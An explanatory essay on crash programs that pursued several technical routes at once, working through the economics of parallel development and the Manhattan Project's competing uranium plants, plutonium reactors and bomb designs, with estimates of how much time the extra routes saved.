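# Crash programs that pursued several technical routes at once

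## How extra routes can save time, and what they cannot shorten

A crash program is an effort, usually run by a government, to reach a technical goal as early as money and people allow. The best known is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Other crash programs produced synthetic rubber and penicillin for the same war, put nuclear missiles on submarines, landed astronauts on the Moon, and developed COVID-19 vaccines. In many of them, nobody knew at the start which technical approach would work soonest, or whether a given one would work at all, so managers funded several at once.

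Part of that money usually goes to work that nobody ends up needing. The common defense of running several routes at once is that it saves calendar time, the time from start to result, rather than hours of labor. The time saved is hard to estimate because crash programs also had large budgets, worked long days and built factories before the product was ready. Some of the waiting had nothing to do with the choice of approach, so extra routes could not shorten it. The same question now arises for AI systems that do AI research. Large numbers of them could try many ideas at once, but they may still have to wait for chips to test each one.

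In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, objected to planners who tried to specify a whole weapon before development began (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). They argued that some apparent duplication was worth its cost when nobody knew which design would succeed, and the bomb project became the standard example.

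### Parallel routes, concurrency and at-risk production

The usual definition of parallel technical routes comes from *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969): "the simultaneous pursuit of two or more distinct approaches to a single task", where completing any one of them would meet the need. The paper contrasts this with a sequential strategy, in which the manager backs the approach that looks best and turns to another only if it fails.

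A second route gives managers better information for their eventual choice and reduces the risk of outright failure. Abernathy and Rosenbloom thought it might also create useful competition. If the favored route wins anyway, the program has spent the full cost of the others and gained only their by-products. Managers can limit that loss by pruning, or stopping some routes before any route reaches the goal. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, therefore favored parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of a program.

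The term "parallel development" is confusing because it has another meaning. *Exploring Parallel Development in the Context of Agile Acquisition* (Drezner and Simpson, 2017) uses it for building the parts of one weapon, such as an aircraft and its radar, on separate timelines under separate managers. The weapon needs all its parts, so its completion date depends on the slowest one, whereas a program with rival routes can finish when the fastest route succeeds.

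Concurrency is the practice of starting a later stage, such as production, before an earlier one, such as testing, has ended. A program can do this with a single route. It saves as much time as the stages overlap, provided the tests bring no bad surprises. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (Glass, 1988), a study for the US Congress, describes the Pershing I missile of the 1960s as a success. The Army approved production more than two years before field testing began, and the missile still met its most critical goals without significant delay or extra cost.

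When the tests do turn up a serious fault, the factory may have to stop while engineers change the design and then rework the weapons already built. Glass points out that the program can then take longer than it would have without the overlap. In the case of the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun no rework could save the program. Production began well before testing ended, the tests raised doubts about the gun's effectiveness, especially at long range, and by the time the program ended in August 1985 the Army had bought 146 of them. Fighter aircraft offer a more recent example. The office in charge of the F-35 at one point considered leaving 108 early aircraft without their upgrades, according to Grazier, in *F-35 Program Office Finally Responds to Concurrency Orphan Report*. (He writes for an advocacy group that wants the Pentagon to test before it buys, but congressional auditors had voiced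 much the same worry decades earlier, in GAO's *Weapon Systems* (1990).)

At-risk production means building plants or making the product before anyone knows that it works. It is a kind of concurrency, but the potential loss is different. Engineers can often repair an early aircraft, at a cost, but if a vaccine fails its trial, the doses are worthless and the plant's value depends on what else it can make. A 2022 policy note on COVID-19 vaccines from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government treated at-risk production separately from parallel routes. One proposal was to pay for manufacturing at the scale of a billion doses during the clinical trials. Another, which a funder could adopt independently, was to invest in a portfolio of candidates.

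Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, lists adding talent (with diminishing returns), overlapping steps and running parallel approaches as separate ways to save time. Crash programs tend to do all of these at once, so an early finish is weak evidence that any one of them saved time.

### The critical path

An extra route saves time only if it shortens the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a program, which sets the earliest finishing date. If a rocket's engine needs 40 months and its guidance system needs 25, adding a second guidance team won't finish the rocket sooner.

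Pich, Loch and De Meyer recount in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* that formal methods for finding the critical path date from the late 1950s and made it possible to plan projects with thousands of activities. The simplest version assumes that the length of every activity is known, which is rarely true in research. When the lengths are unknown, nobody can identify the critical path in advance. Later methods therefore estimated how likely each task was to be on the path.

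Some steps on the path are serial, meaning that they cannot start until another step ends and that more people or money cannot shorten them much. If engineers want to see whether a part survives a year of use, and they have no way to speed up the wear, the test takes a year.

### A worked example

Suppose a program can choose among several routes, all of which will work. Each takes between 24 and 60 months, with every length in between equally likely, and the routes do not affect one another. The first to finish then passes a 12-month test.

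A single route takes 42 months on average, so the program takes 54. With two routes, the program has to wait only for the first to finish. Two finishing dates placed at random in a 36-month period divide it into three gaps that average 12 months each, so the first route finishes on average 12 months into the period, at month 36. With n routes there are n + 1 gaps, and the first route finishes after an average of 24 + 36/(n + 1) months.

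| Routes | Average wait for the first finisher (months) | Total with the test (months) | Saved by the last route added (months) | Chance that the first finisher needs more than 51 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 54 | – | 25% |
| 2 | 36 | 48 | 6 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 33 | 45 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 31.2 | 43.2 | 1.8 | 0.4% |

Each added route saves much less time than the one before. The second saves six months and the fourth less than two, even if they cost the same. Lenfle reports that RAND's researchers came to a similar view of real projects, concluding that extra trials added little beyond three or four. Even a hundred routes could not bring the total below 36 months, because the fastest possible route takes 24 months and the test takes 12. Halving the test, if that were possible, would save as much time as adding the second route.

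If the program needed both of two routes, as an aircraft needs both its airframe and its radar, the average wait would be 48 months, compared with 42 months for a single route and 36 months when either of two routes would be enough.

A program may also need a factory that takes, say, 18 months to build and has to suit the winning route. With three routes, the first product is delivered after 63 months on average if the builders wait for the test result, and after 51 if they start building when the test starts. At-risk production therefore saves 12 months, more than the nine saved by the two extra routes. Because the factory takes longer than the test, it is now on the critical path, and a quicker test would no longer bring the delivery date forward. It would still let the builders find out sooner if they were building for the wrong route and wasting their money.

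In 1961, the RAND economist Richard Nelson published an example for a fighter aircraft. Building and flying a prototype takes 20 months and shows whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40% chance, needs another 20 months, and a poor one needs another 50. The average time to a finished aircraft is 58 months with one prototype and 50.8 with two. Two prototypes are also slightly cheaper, at $88 million against $90 million, because they make it less likely that the program will have to continue with a poor design. Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out the option of testing one prototype and building another only if the first design is poor. With up to three tries, that takes 65.7 months on average and costs $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans.

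### When routes can fail, and fail together

Suppose the earlier routes of 24 to 60 months each have only a 50% chance of working, and their outcomes are independent. The probability that all three routes in a set fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so the chance that at least one works is 87.5%, compared with 50% for a single route.

That calculation assumes the routes succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead there is a 20% chance of a common obstacle that stops every route, such as a material that nobody can purify. To keep each route's overall chance of success at 50%, its chance without the obstacle must be 62.5%. Three routes then give a 75.8% chance of at least one success, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 80%.

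Shared delays also reduce the time that extra routes save. If every route takes 24 months, plus a shared delay of up to 18 months and a separate delay of its own of up to 18 months, one route still averages 42 months. With three routes, the first finishes after an average of 37.5 months, compared with 33 when the delays were independent. This halves the saving from 9 months to 4.5, because running routes in parallel does not shorten a delay they all share.

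The routes in most programs are probably somewhat dependent on one another, since rival teams read the same papers, buy from the same suppliers and wait for the same test site. Scherer warns that a single organization running several trials may favor certain broad approaches, making the trials more alike than if they had been chosen at random. Dependence can also help when teams learn from one another's routes while the work is under way. In Scherer's earlier models, this strengthened the case for parallel work, whereas lessons that came only after a project ended favored running the projects one after another.

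### Speed and insurance

In 1962 Scherer and Merton Peck described the aim of parallel work as making sure that "at least one approach will hit the mark at the earliest possible moment". This description combines two separate benefits. Extra routes can bring the expected date forward when any of them may well finish first. If they matter only when the favorite fails or stalls, they just insure against a very late date.

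In the example with 50% chances, extra routes save time in both ways. If a failing route takes as long to fail as a working one takes to succeed, a program that runs three routes together reaches its first success after 38.1 months on average, when at least one works. Running the same three one after another until one works gives the same 87.5% chance of success but takes 66 months on average. Of the 28 months saved, only about three come from cases in which the first choice works but a rival beats it. The other 25 come from cases in which the first choice fails and a replacement is already well under way.

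A backup route that is slower than the favorite saves time only if the favorite fails. Suppose the favorite needs 30 months and works nine times out of ten, while a dependable alternative needs 50. Starting both at once, rather than waiting to see whether the favorite fails, makes no difference to the finish date in nine programs out of ten. In the tenth, the program ends at month 50 instead of month 80, which brings the average finish forward by three months.

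The difference matters for reading history because each program ran only once. To estimate how much time the extra routes saved, one has to estimate what would have happened without them, which depends on the single route the managers would have picked. If they would have picked the winning route, the others saved little or no time, although pursuing them may still have been sensible. If they would have picked a different one, the extra routes could have saved years. The estimate also has to account for the engineers and money that dropping the other routes would have freed. Some of these would have gone to the remaining route, which might then have finished sooner than it actually did.

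## Uranium and plutonium by several routes, 1941–1945

The atomic bomb project spent most of its money on making the bomb's explosive material, and its managers kept changing which route they favored.

### Why the material was the hard part

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy nucleus, which releases energy and more neutrons, and these split other nuclei in a chain reaction. By 1941 American physicists were considering two materials that might react fast enough to explode. The first was uranium-235, a light form, or isotope, that makes up only 0.72% of the natural metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The second was plutonium, which forms after uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified it early in 1941.

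The two isotopes of uranium behave alike in chemical reactions, so a plant that separates them must use their mass difference of three parts in 238. Gosling (2010) reports in *The Manhattan Project*, a US Department of Energy history, that one laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram. In November 1941 an American review committee thought a bomb would take between 2 and 100 kilograms.

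Plutonium is a different element from uranium, so chemists can dissolve the irradiated uranium and extract the plutonium. This is much easier than separating uranium isotopes, but in 1941 nobody had built a reactor to supply the neutrons. Engineers also had to scale up the extraction process about a billionfold to get from Seaborg's laboratory bench to a factory.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that isotope separation took about 60% of the project's budget and that the uranium bomb cost about three times as much as the plutonium bomb. Those figures imply that plutonium took roughly another 20%. Most of this money went into plants, so adding a route meant paying for another huge factory as well as another team of scientists. Nelson favored parallel work in the cheap early stages, but the bomb project continued three routes into the expensive stages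 too.

### Picking a favorite, 1941–1942

The British made the first firm recommendation in July 1941, when a committee code-named MAUD called for gaseous diffusion on a massive scale and dismissed the other methods, including plutonium. Many American scientists at first preferred the centrifuge, which got much of the early money before the project dropped it in November 1942. By the fall of 1942, the electromagnetic method of Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist, was so far ahead that the scientific committee considered pursuing it alone, but one member talked the others out of it. Then a review group under Warren Lewis of MIT toured the laboratories, ranked gaseous diffusion first and advised building only a small electromagnetic plant. If the program had been limited to one route, its managers could plausibly have chosen gaseous diffusion, the centrifuge or the electromagnetic method,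 depending on the month in which they decided.

In May 1942 James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote to Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, to argue against choosing among five methods of making bomb material. All five were about to enter expensive pilot development and looked equally promising, but Conant expected some to take longer than others, perhaps by six months or a year, because of unforeseen delays. Anyone who discarded some of them at that stage, he wrote, "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle).

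This argument is mostly about speed and only slightly about the danger that every method might fail. Judging by Conant's own figures, the gain was probably fairly modest. If five finishing dates fall at random within twelve months, the earliest comes, on average, two months in, and one picked blindly comes six months in. The four extra routes would then save about four months. For a government that feared a German bomb, that may well have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

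Later that May the leaders of the uranium program recommended taking four processes to the pilot stage and full production planning as fast as possible. Gosling writes that they did so because they could not pick a front-runner, at a time when money was easy to get.

On October 5, 1942, Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had taken command in September, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material a bomb would need. He expected an error of 25% or 50%, but they told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. An estimate of 100 pounds could therefore mean anything from 10 pounds to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer told to expect between ten and a thousand guests. A plant designed for one bomb a month might make ten a month, or one every ten months.

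Extra routes gave only partial protection against the risk that a bomb would need more material than expected, because a larger requirement would slow all of them at once. They did add capacity, but so did enlarging a route already under way. In July 1943 Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory in New Mexico, warned that a bomb would take three times as much material as earlier estimated. Groves responded by doubling the electromagnetic plant.

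Groves's rule for choosing between a good method and a promising one was to build both, since time mattered more than money. In November 1942 he and the committees above him also decided to skip the pilot plants, the small working versions of a factory that a chemical company would normally build first to find faults while they were still cheap to fix. The project would take gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and plutonium production straight from the laboratory to full scale, adding concurrency to its parallel routes. Groves later wrote that he and his colleagues always assumed success long before they had any real basis for it, because they saw no other way to compress the schedule.

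### Four plants

The project built three uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a plutonium works at Hanford, Washington. Ord gives the cost shares of Y-12 and K-25. The other two shares in the table are inferences from his totals.

| Plant | Process | Construction began | First product | Share of project cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | Electromagnetic separation | February 1943 | Early 1944 | 25% |
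| K-25 | Gaseous diffusion | June 1943 | January 1945 | 27% |
| Hanford | Plutonium from reactors | August 1943 | Early 1945 | About 20% |
| S-50 | Liquid thermal diffusion | Summer 1944 | Late fall 1944 | At most 8% |

Y-12 yielded its first product about a year before K-25 and Hanford did, a gap close to the upper end of Conant's guess. But these first products amounted to much less material than a bomb needed.

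At Y-12, operators gave uranium atoms an electric charge and sent them through a vacuum tank inside a magnetic field. The field bent the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes arrived at slightly different places, where separate pockets collected them. The main advantage was that a few tanks could start producing usefully enriched uranium before the rest of the plant existed, whereas a diffusion plant enriches uranium only slightly until much of its chain is running. But each tank handled very little uranium. Engineers arranged the tanks in "racetracks" of 96 around enormous magnets, and copper was so scarce that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils.

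Builders broke ground in February 1943, a month before the engineers settled the design. Groves wanted the first racetrack running by July 1. When operators started it that fall, the tanks leaked, the magnets pulled them out of line, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the coils. Groves shut the racetrack down on December 15 and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second racetrack started in January 1944 and broke down almost as often, but by the end of February it had made about 200 grams of uranium enriched to 12%.

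Gosling blames these failures on the lack of a pilot plant. The first four racetracks did not run together until April 1944, four months late. It is unclear whether skipping the pilot plant lost time overall, because the original schedule did not include the time one would have taken.

K-25 used uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive gas. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and move slightly faster, so they pass through a porous barrier a little more often. At best, one pass multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by the square root of the ratio of the molecular weights, 352 and 349. This is 1.0043, an increase of less than half a percent. Even with perfect barriers, natural uranium would need more than 1,600 passes to reach 90% uranium-235. The plant was therefore a very long chain of pumps and barriers, housed in a U-shaped row of buildings half a mile long.

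The main difficulty was the barrier, which had to resist the gas and have millions of submicroscopic holes in every square inch. Nobody could make it well enough in quantity, but work on the main buildings began anyway in September 1943. Early in 1944, Groves ordered a crash program to solve the barrier problem. By that summer even the British, who had championed gaseous diffusion, had given up on it and were urging the Americans to expand Y-12. The barriers were in place the following winter. According to Ord, 89% of K-25's cost went into building the plant rather than running it, so Groves had committed a large part of the money before anyone knew whether the process would work, and few later programs matched this scale of at-risk production.

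### Reactors at Hanford

The reactors built at Hanford to make plutonium were large blocks of graphite with uranium slugs in channels running through them. The graphite slowed the neutrons released by fission, which made them more likely to split uranium-235 nuclei and keep the reaction going. Some of the other neutrons turned uranium-238 into plutonium. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor on December 2, 1942, at half a watt. The day before, Groves had told DuPont, a chemical company, to start designing and building the production plant.

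Engineers also had competing designs within this route, but much of the competition took place on paper. They compared reactors cooled by helium, water and liquid bismuth, along with a design that used heavy water to slow the neutrons. DuPont favored its own helium design until February 1943, when one of its managers, Crawford Greenewalt, reluctantly decided that the Chicago laboratory's water-cooled design had fewer problems. Dropping the other designs cost little at that point, because nobody had started building at Hanford.

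DuPont insisted on one intermediate step, a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge called X-10, which started up in November 1943. X-10 was only a partial rehearsal for the Hanford reactors, because it was air-cooled while they would use river water, and builders had already broken ground at Hanford in August. It proved more useful for the chemistry, since DuPont could test plutonium extraction there.

Problems with making the fuel slugs nearly delayed the whole plant. Each slug needed an airtight aluminum can to protect the uranium from the cooling water, and many of the early cans failed vacuum tests because of bad welds. In the summer of 1944 the project's leaders still feared that they would not have enough slugs to load the first reactor.

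Workers loaded the reactor in September. Early on September 27 it ran at higher power than any reactor before it, but after about three hours the power began to fall. By the evening of the next day the reactor had stopped altogether. It restarted by the following morning and climbed back to its earlier level, then the power fell again. The cause was xenon-135, a fission product that absorbed neutrons faster than the reactor could supply them. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed and the reaction could resume.

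DuPont's engineers had provided many more fuel channels than the design called for, over the objections of scientists who thought the engineers too cautious. With fuel in the extra channels, the reactor could produce enough neutrons to overcome the xenon. The Department of Energy puts the delay at several months. Los Alamos received its first plutonium from Hanford on February 2, 1945. Without the spare channels the delay would presumably have been much longer, because the three Hanford reactors shared a basic design, and the same flaw would have stopped all of them and any others built the same way.

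### Rivals become stages

By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, and it was still far from clear that any plant would deliver enough material before the war ended. The uranium plants solved this problem partly by no longer competing with each other.

Groves made the first move in the late summer of 1943, when he gave up on having K-25 produce bomb-grade uranium and cut out the upper part of its chain, which was the most troublesome. K-25 would now enrich uranium to about 50%, and Y-12 would enrich it the rest of the way. As the barrier problem dragged on, he had to lower his expectations of K-25 further.

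The second move was to bring in liquid thermal diffusion, which the project had already rejected. The process uses two upright pipes, one inside the other, with liquid uranium hexafluoride in the narrow gap between them. Steam heats the inner pipe and water cools the outer one. The lighter isotope tends to gather near the hot wall, where the liquid rises, so the top of the column slowly becomes richer in uranium-235. The government's uranium committee had looked at the method in 1940 and decided not to pursue it. Bush and Conant considered it in 1942 and concluded it would take too long.

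Its inventor, the physicist Philip Abelson, carried on anyway with money from the Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. President Roosevelt had told the Army to keep the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves knew little about Abelson's work. In the spring of 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, brought it to Groves's attention. Oppenheimer pointed out that even if the process enriched natural uranium only slightly, and not to bomb grade, the other plants could use the product as a better starting material.

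Groves approved a full-scale plant in late June. According to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico, 21 firms turned the job down before H. K. Ferguson, a Cleveland engineering company, accepted it with a 90-day deadline. Ferguson could move quickly because it was essentially making 21 copies of the plant Abelson was building for the Navy in Philadelphia, and because K-25's power station, by then almost complete, could supply the steam. The new plant, S-50, had 2,142 columns, each 48 feet high.

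Once all three plants were working, uranium passed from S-50 to K-25 and then to Y-12. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* gives the proportion of uranium-235 at each stage. S-50 raised it from 0.72% to at most 0.9%. (The Nuclear Museum gives a higher figure of 1–2%.) K-25 brought it to 1.1%, and later to 7% and 23% as more of the plant came into use. Y-12 took it up to 90%.

S-50's slight enrichment mattered because Y-12 could process only a limited amount of uranium a day. If a Y-12 tank catches the same fraction of the uranium-235 passing through it at any enrichment, then compared with natural uranium, feed at 0.9% yields a quarter more and feed at 7% yields almost ten times as much. Putting the electromagnetic plant last also suited its strengths, since it worked well at high purity but cost more than the others for each unit of enrichment.

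### Choosing, combining and adding

Lenfle uses this episode to argue that managers running several routes at once have at least three options besides choosing one. They can move people and money between routes without closing any, as Oppenheimer did when he shifted most of Los Alamos from one bomb design to another in 1944. They can connect routes that began as rivals, or add a new route late, even one they had turned down. The economists who first used the bomb project as an example thought of parallel work as a contest, in which managers start several routes, learn more about each and then choose one.

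In Lenfle's view, the uranium plants were easy to connect because each took in uranium and put out uranium with more of the light isotope in it. His claim that the project could combine them without modifying production seems too strong, since Gosling describes extensive redesign of Y-12's tanks, doors and liners so that its first-stage racetracks could handle material from K-25. The plants were still relatively easy to connect, because altering tanks is far less work than inventing a process. Combining them also required someone with a view of all the routes, which few people had because of the project's secrecy. Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols, worked out the complicated schedule for routing each plant's product.

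Lenfle's chronology is also a little too neat. Groves made K-25 a feeder for Y-12 a year before the mid-1944 crisis that, in Lenfle's account, forced the project's leaders to reconsider a pure race. Routes were also combined in the plutonium chemistry, without a crisis. DuPont had two main candidates for extracting plutonium, bismuth phosphate and lanthanum fluoride, and Greenewalt chose the first in 1943. Trials at Oak Ridge then showed that bismuth phosphate did not suit the later step of concentrating the plutonium, while lanthanum fluoride worked well, so Hanford used both in sequence. Combining routes may therefore be more common than Lenfle's account of a dramatic rescue implies, which if anything supports his argument.

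When routes are combined, an extra one can save time by speeding up the others rather than by reaching the goal first. S-50 could never have made bomb material by itself, so it could only help the other plants accumulate enough uranium for a bomb sooner.

According to the Nuclear Museum, Abelson thought that S-50 had shortened the war by seven days. He told an interviewer in 2002 that it was "not an enormous difference, but it made a difference". The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Navy's Role in the Development and Employment of the Atomic Bomb* credits the process with shortening the war by eight days, without naming the source of the estimate. Both figures assume that a delay to the uranium bomb would have delayed Japan's surrender by the same amount.

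Both sources have an interest in the claim, since one figure comes from the inventor and the other from the service that paid him. Still, the claim is small, and its size is believable because a quarter more output from Y-12 for a month would equal about a week's production.

It is harder to reconcile with Lenfle's judgment that using thermal diffusion, and later gaseous diffusion, to feed Y-12 "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb". If S-50 saved only a week, most of any benefit must have come from K-25, whose product was much richer. Starting S-50 earlier might have saved more time, because Y-12 was short of good feed throughout 1944. But S-50 ran on steam from K-25's power station, which had been under construction only since June 1943, so a much earlier start would have required building a separate steam supply.

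## Two bomb designs and what fixed the date of the first weapon, 1943–1945

Even with enough uranium-235 or plutonium, Los Alamos had to design a bomb that would explode. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. The smallest amount that keeps the reaction going is the critical mass. A bomb has to hold its material below that limit, then take it well past it in a tiny fraction of a second. If a stray neutron starts the reaction too early, the heat drives the material apart before much of it has split, and the bomb fizzles.

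### The gun and its backup

The gun design was the obvious solution because engineers already knew a great deal about guns. An explosive charge fires one piece of uranium or plutonium down a barrel into another, and the two together exceed the critical mass.

In the implosion design, explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium go off together and compress it. Neutrons are then more likely to hit a nucleus before they escape, so a ball that could not sustain a chain reaction now can. This happens faster than in the gun design, but the pressure has to arrive evenly from every side, which nobody had ever achieved with explosives.

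When Los Alamos opened in 1943, the gun design had priority for both uranium and plutonium. Most of the work went into the plutonium gun, according to Lenfle, because scientists knew less about plutonium and because a gun that worked with it would work with uranium after minor changes. Oppenheimer assigned a small group to study implosion in case the plutonium gun failed. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which he did not expect to have during the war.

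The implosion group soon grew. In the fall of 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann pointed out the advantages of using much more explosive, and scientists at Los Alamos began to see that implosion could make a far more efficient bomb than the gun. The laboratory's governing board agreed in October to strengthen the work, and by the end of the year implosion had roughly the same priority as the gun. Implosion, the backup, therefore received growing support for about nine months before anyone needed it, mostly because it promised a better weapon.

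### The crisis of 1944

Until the spring of 1944, Los Alamos had only tiny samples of plutonium, made with a particle accelerator at Berkeley. In April the first reactor-made samples arrived from X-10, the trial reactor at Oak Ridge. A few nuclei in any sample split without being hit by a neutron, a process called spontaneous fission, and the neutrons they release can set off a bomb too early. The rate of spontaneous fission was about five times as high in the new samples as in the old ones.

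The cause was plutonium-240, a heavier isotope that undergoes spontaneous fission far more often than plutonium-239. It forms when plutonium-239 in a reactor absorbs another neutron. Its proportion rises the longer the fuel is irradiated, so plutonium from Hanford's much more powerful reactors would contain even more of it. Further measurements gave the same result, and in July the project's leaders accepted that no gun could bring two pieces of this plutonium together fast enough.

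They could in principle have removed the plutonium-240, but that would have required separating isotopes again. Plutonium had been attractive because it avoided that step, and there was no time to build another separation plant. Implosion was the only option left for a plutonium bomb, and the experiments so far were discouraging.

By then the project had spent heavily on Hanford. Gosling reports that the first reactor and the first chemical separation plant were almost complete and the second reactor was half built. The project had no usable design for a plutonium bomb, and because the uranium plants were behind schedule, it did not have enough enriched uranium for the gun design.

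Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in about two weeks. He created one division under the physicist Robert Bacher to study implosion and design the bomb, and another under the chemist George Kistiakowsky to develop the explosives. Work on the uranium gun continued with little trouble, partly because engineers had already proved the faster gun meant for plutonium. Abandoning the plutonium gun also made the chemists' work easier, because implosion could tolerate much more contamination. The gun had required extraordinarily pure plutonium because impurities of light elements also give off neutrons.

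The implosion teams again tried several approaches to each problem, including how to shape the explosive so that its blast converged evenly. Lenfle thinks Oppenheimer froze the design on February 28, 1945, while Gosling dates its approval to March. Los Alamos gave up its other versions in April because it was running out of time, before anyone had shown that the chosen version worked. A group at the California Institute of Technology did keep a standby program going.

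Los Alamos froze the uranium gun design in February and was confident enough to skip a full test. Implosion was too uncertain to go untested, so Groves reluctantly agreed to use scarce plutonium on a trial. The planners scheduled the test, code-named Trinity, for July 4, but it took place in the New Mexico desert on July 16. The explosion was equivalent to about 20,000 tons of TNT, four times what the laboratory's theorists had expected that spring. The United States dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on August 9.

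### What each bomb was waiting for

The amounts of bomb material on hand in 1945 remained secret for decades. In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025) pieced them together from parts of the project's classified official history that the government had released at different times. He took the uranium figures from a readable graph and its accompanying text. He got the plutonium figures by measuring lines on a barely legible microfilm copy, and checked them against a graph of deliveries to Los Alamos.

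His figures below for the two materials at Los Alamos are running totals, so they include material the project had already used. A gun bomb needed 64 kg of enriched uranium, and an implosion bomb needed 6.2 kg of plutonium.

| Date in 1945 | Enriched uranium (kg) | Gun bombs' worth | Plutonium (kg) | Implosion bombs' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | 38.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| About May 20 | 44.6 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
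| About July 17 | 64.3 | 1.0 | 16.2 | 2.6 |
| About August 12 | 80.8 | 1.3 | 24.3 | 3.9 |
| September 9 (plutonium: August 29) | 104.4 | 1.6 | 27.6 | 4.5 |

The supply of uranium clearly determined when the uranium bomb was ready. Its design was finished in February, but in early March Los Alamos had received only about 40% of the uranium it needed. The total reached 64 kg around July 17, and the bomb was dropped on Hiroshima 20 days later. Each week saved in producing uranium at Oak Ridge could have made the bomb ready about a week earlier.

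For the plutonium bomb, the supply of material was less decisive. Los Alamos had received 6.4 kg of plutonium by May 30, enough for one bomb, but the Trinity test came almost seven weeks later. Chemists needed some of that time to turn the plutonium into metal and shape it, and experiments may have used up a little of it. Even so, work on the explosives and the rest of the implosion design probably delayed the test more than plutonium production at Hanford did. Enough plutonium for a second bomb had arrived by June 27 and enough for a third by August 1.

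Wellerstein estimates that there would not have been enough uranium for a second gun bomb until mid-September. That looks slightly early, because his table shows the project still 24 kg short of the required 128 kg on September 9. At the average rate of the following months, it would have reached that amount around the end of September. If the uranium had been more highly enriched, the designers might have managed with somewhat less, which would bring the date closer to his estimate.

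### With only one material

If the project had pursued only uranium, and Oak Ridge had progressed as it did, the first bomb would have been ready on the same date. Wellerstein estimates that later bombs would have come about two months apart. His figures imply that this gap would have shrunk to less than six weeks by the end of the year as the plants improved. Los Alamos could also have tried to adapt implosion to uranium, which would have required much less uranium per bomb. Wellerstein thinks that if the war had continued, the project would probably have stopped making gun bombs and used uranium and plutonium together in implosion bombs.

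With plutonium alone, the first bomb would have fallen on August 9 instead of August 6, again assuming that nothing else changed. More bombs would have followed fairly quickly. Wellerstein estimates that Hanford had separated nearly 33 kg of plutonium by the end of August, enough for five bombs including the one used at Trinity. But every bomb would have depended on implosion, and if the Trinity test had failed, the United States would have had a growing stock of plutonium and no way to use it until someone found the fault.

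By this estimate, having both materials brought the first bomb forward by at most three days. Ord thinks the two routes probably finished so close together because of strict timetabling and a willingness to spend whatever it took. Groves had promised the Army's leaders a uranium bomb by August 1, and he kept adding capacity at Oak Ridge to meet that date. Finishing dates tend to converge when managers send help to whichever route is late, so the near tie doesn't show that the two routes would have been equally fast without that help.

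The time saved looks larger if the goal was two bombs rather than one. With uranium alone, the second attack could hardly have come before early October, so adding plutonium brought it forward by about two months. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023), there were two types because there was only enough uranium for one gun bomb and the government knew it would need more than one weapon. That explains why both types were useful in August 1945, but not why Los Alamos began work on implosion in 1943, when it still expected to use guns for both materials.

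### Putting everything into one route

These comparisons leave out the money and staff that dropping a route would have freed. By Ord's figures, isotope separation cost about three times as much as Hanford, so moving Hanford's money to isotope separation would have raised spending on it by about a third.

If this had also raised uranium output by a third from the beginning, Los Alamos would have had its 64 kg around the end of May, almost seven weeks earlier than it did. The gun design was already finished, so the first bomb might have been ready in June.

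Concentrating on uranium probably could not have gained much more than that. Money could pay for more electromagnetic tanks at Y-12, but it could not quickly produce a working barrier for K-25, and large plants took a year or more to build. Groves had already doubled Y-12 without giving up Hanford, which suggests that plutonium's share of the budget was not holding uranium back. The best scientists were harder to find than money. Ord notes that scientific work accounted for only 8% of the cost, but that no country could have added many more elite scientists before the war ended.

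Concentrating on plutonium would have freed three times as much money, with less obvious benefit. More reactors would not have helped much, because the first bomb's worth of plutonium arrived weeks before the test. Implosion was the slow part, and most of Los Alamos was already working on it after July 1944. A few good physicists from Oak Ridge might have helped with implosion, but the thousands of construction workers there would not have.

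Starting serious work on implosion sooner might have saved more time. But plutonium would have given the leaders a reason to do so only if they had known about the plutonium-240 problem before they had any reactor-made plutonium to measure. Ord suggests that such a warning could have led the project to abandon plutonium altogether, because implosion looked so difficult, so it may have been lucky that the project learned of the problem late.

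Other counterfactuals involve choosing a different route rather than fewer routes. Scientific American's *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age* presents physicist and novelist Gregory Benford's argument that the United States could have had the bomb a year earlier with a single different decision, to keep the centrifuge that the project dropped in 1942. His argument accompanies a novel, and it depends on wartime engineers solving problems that had defeated them.

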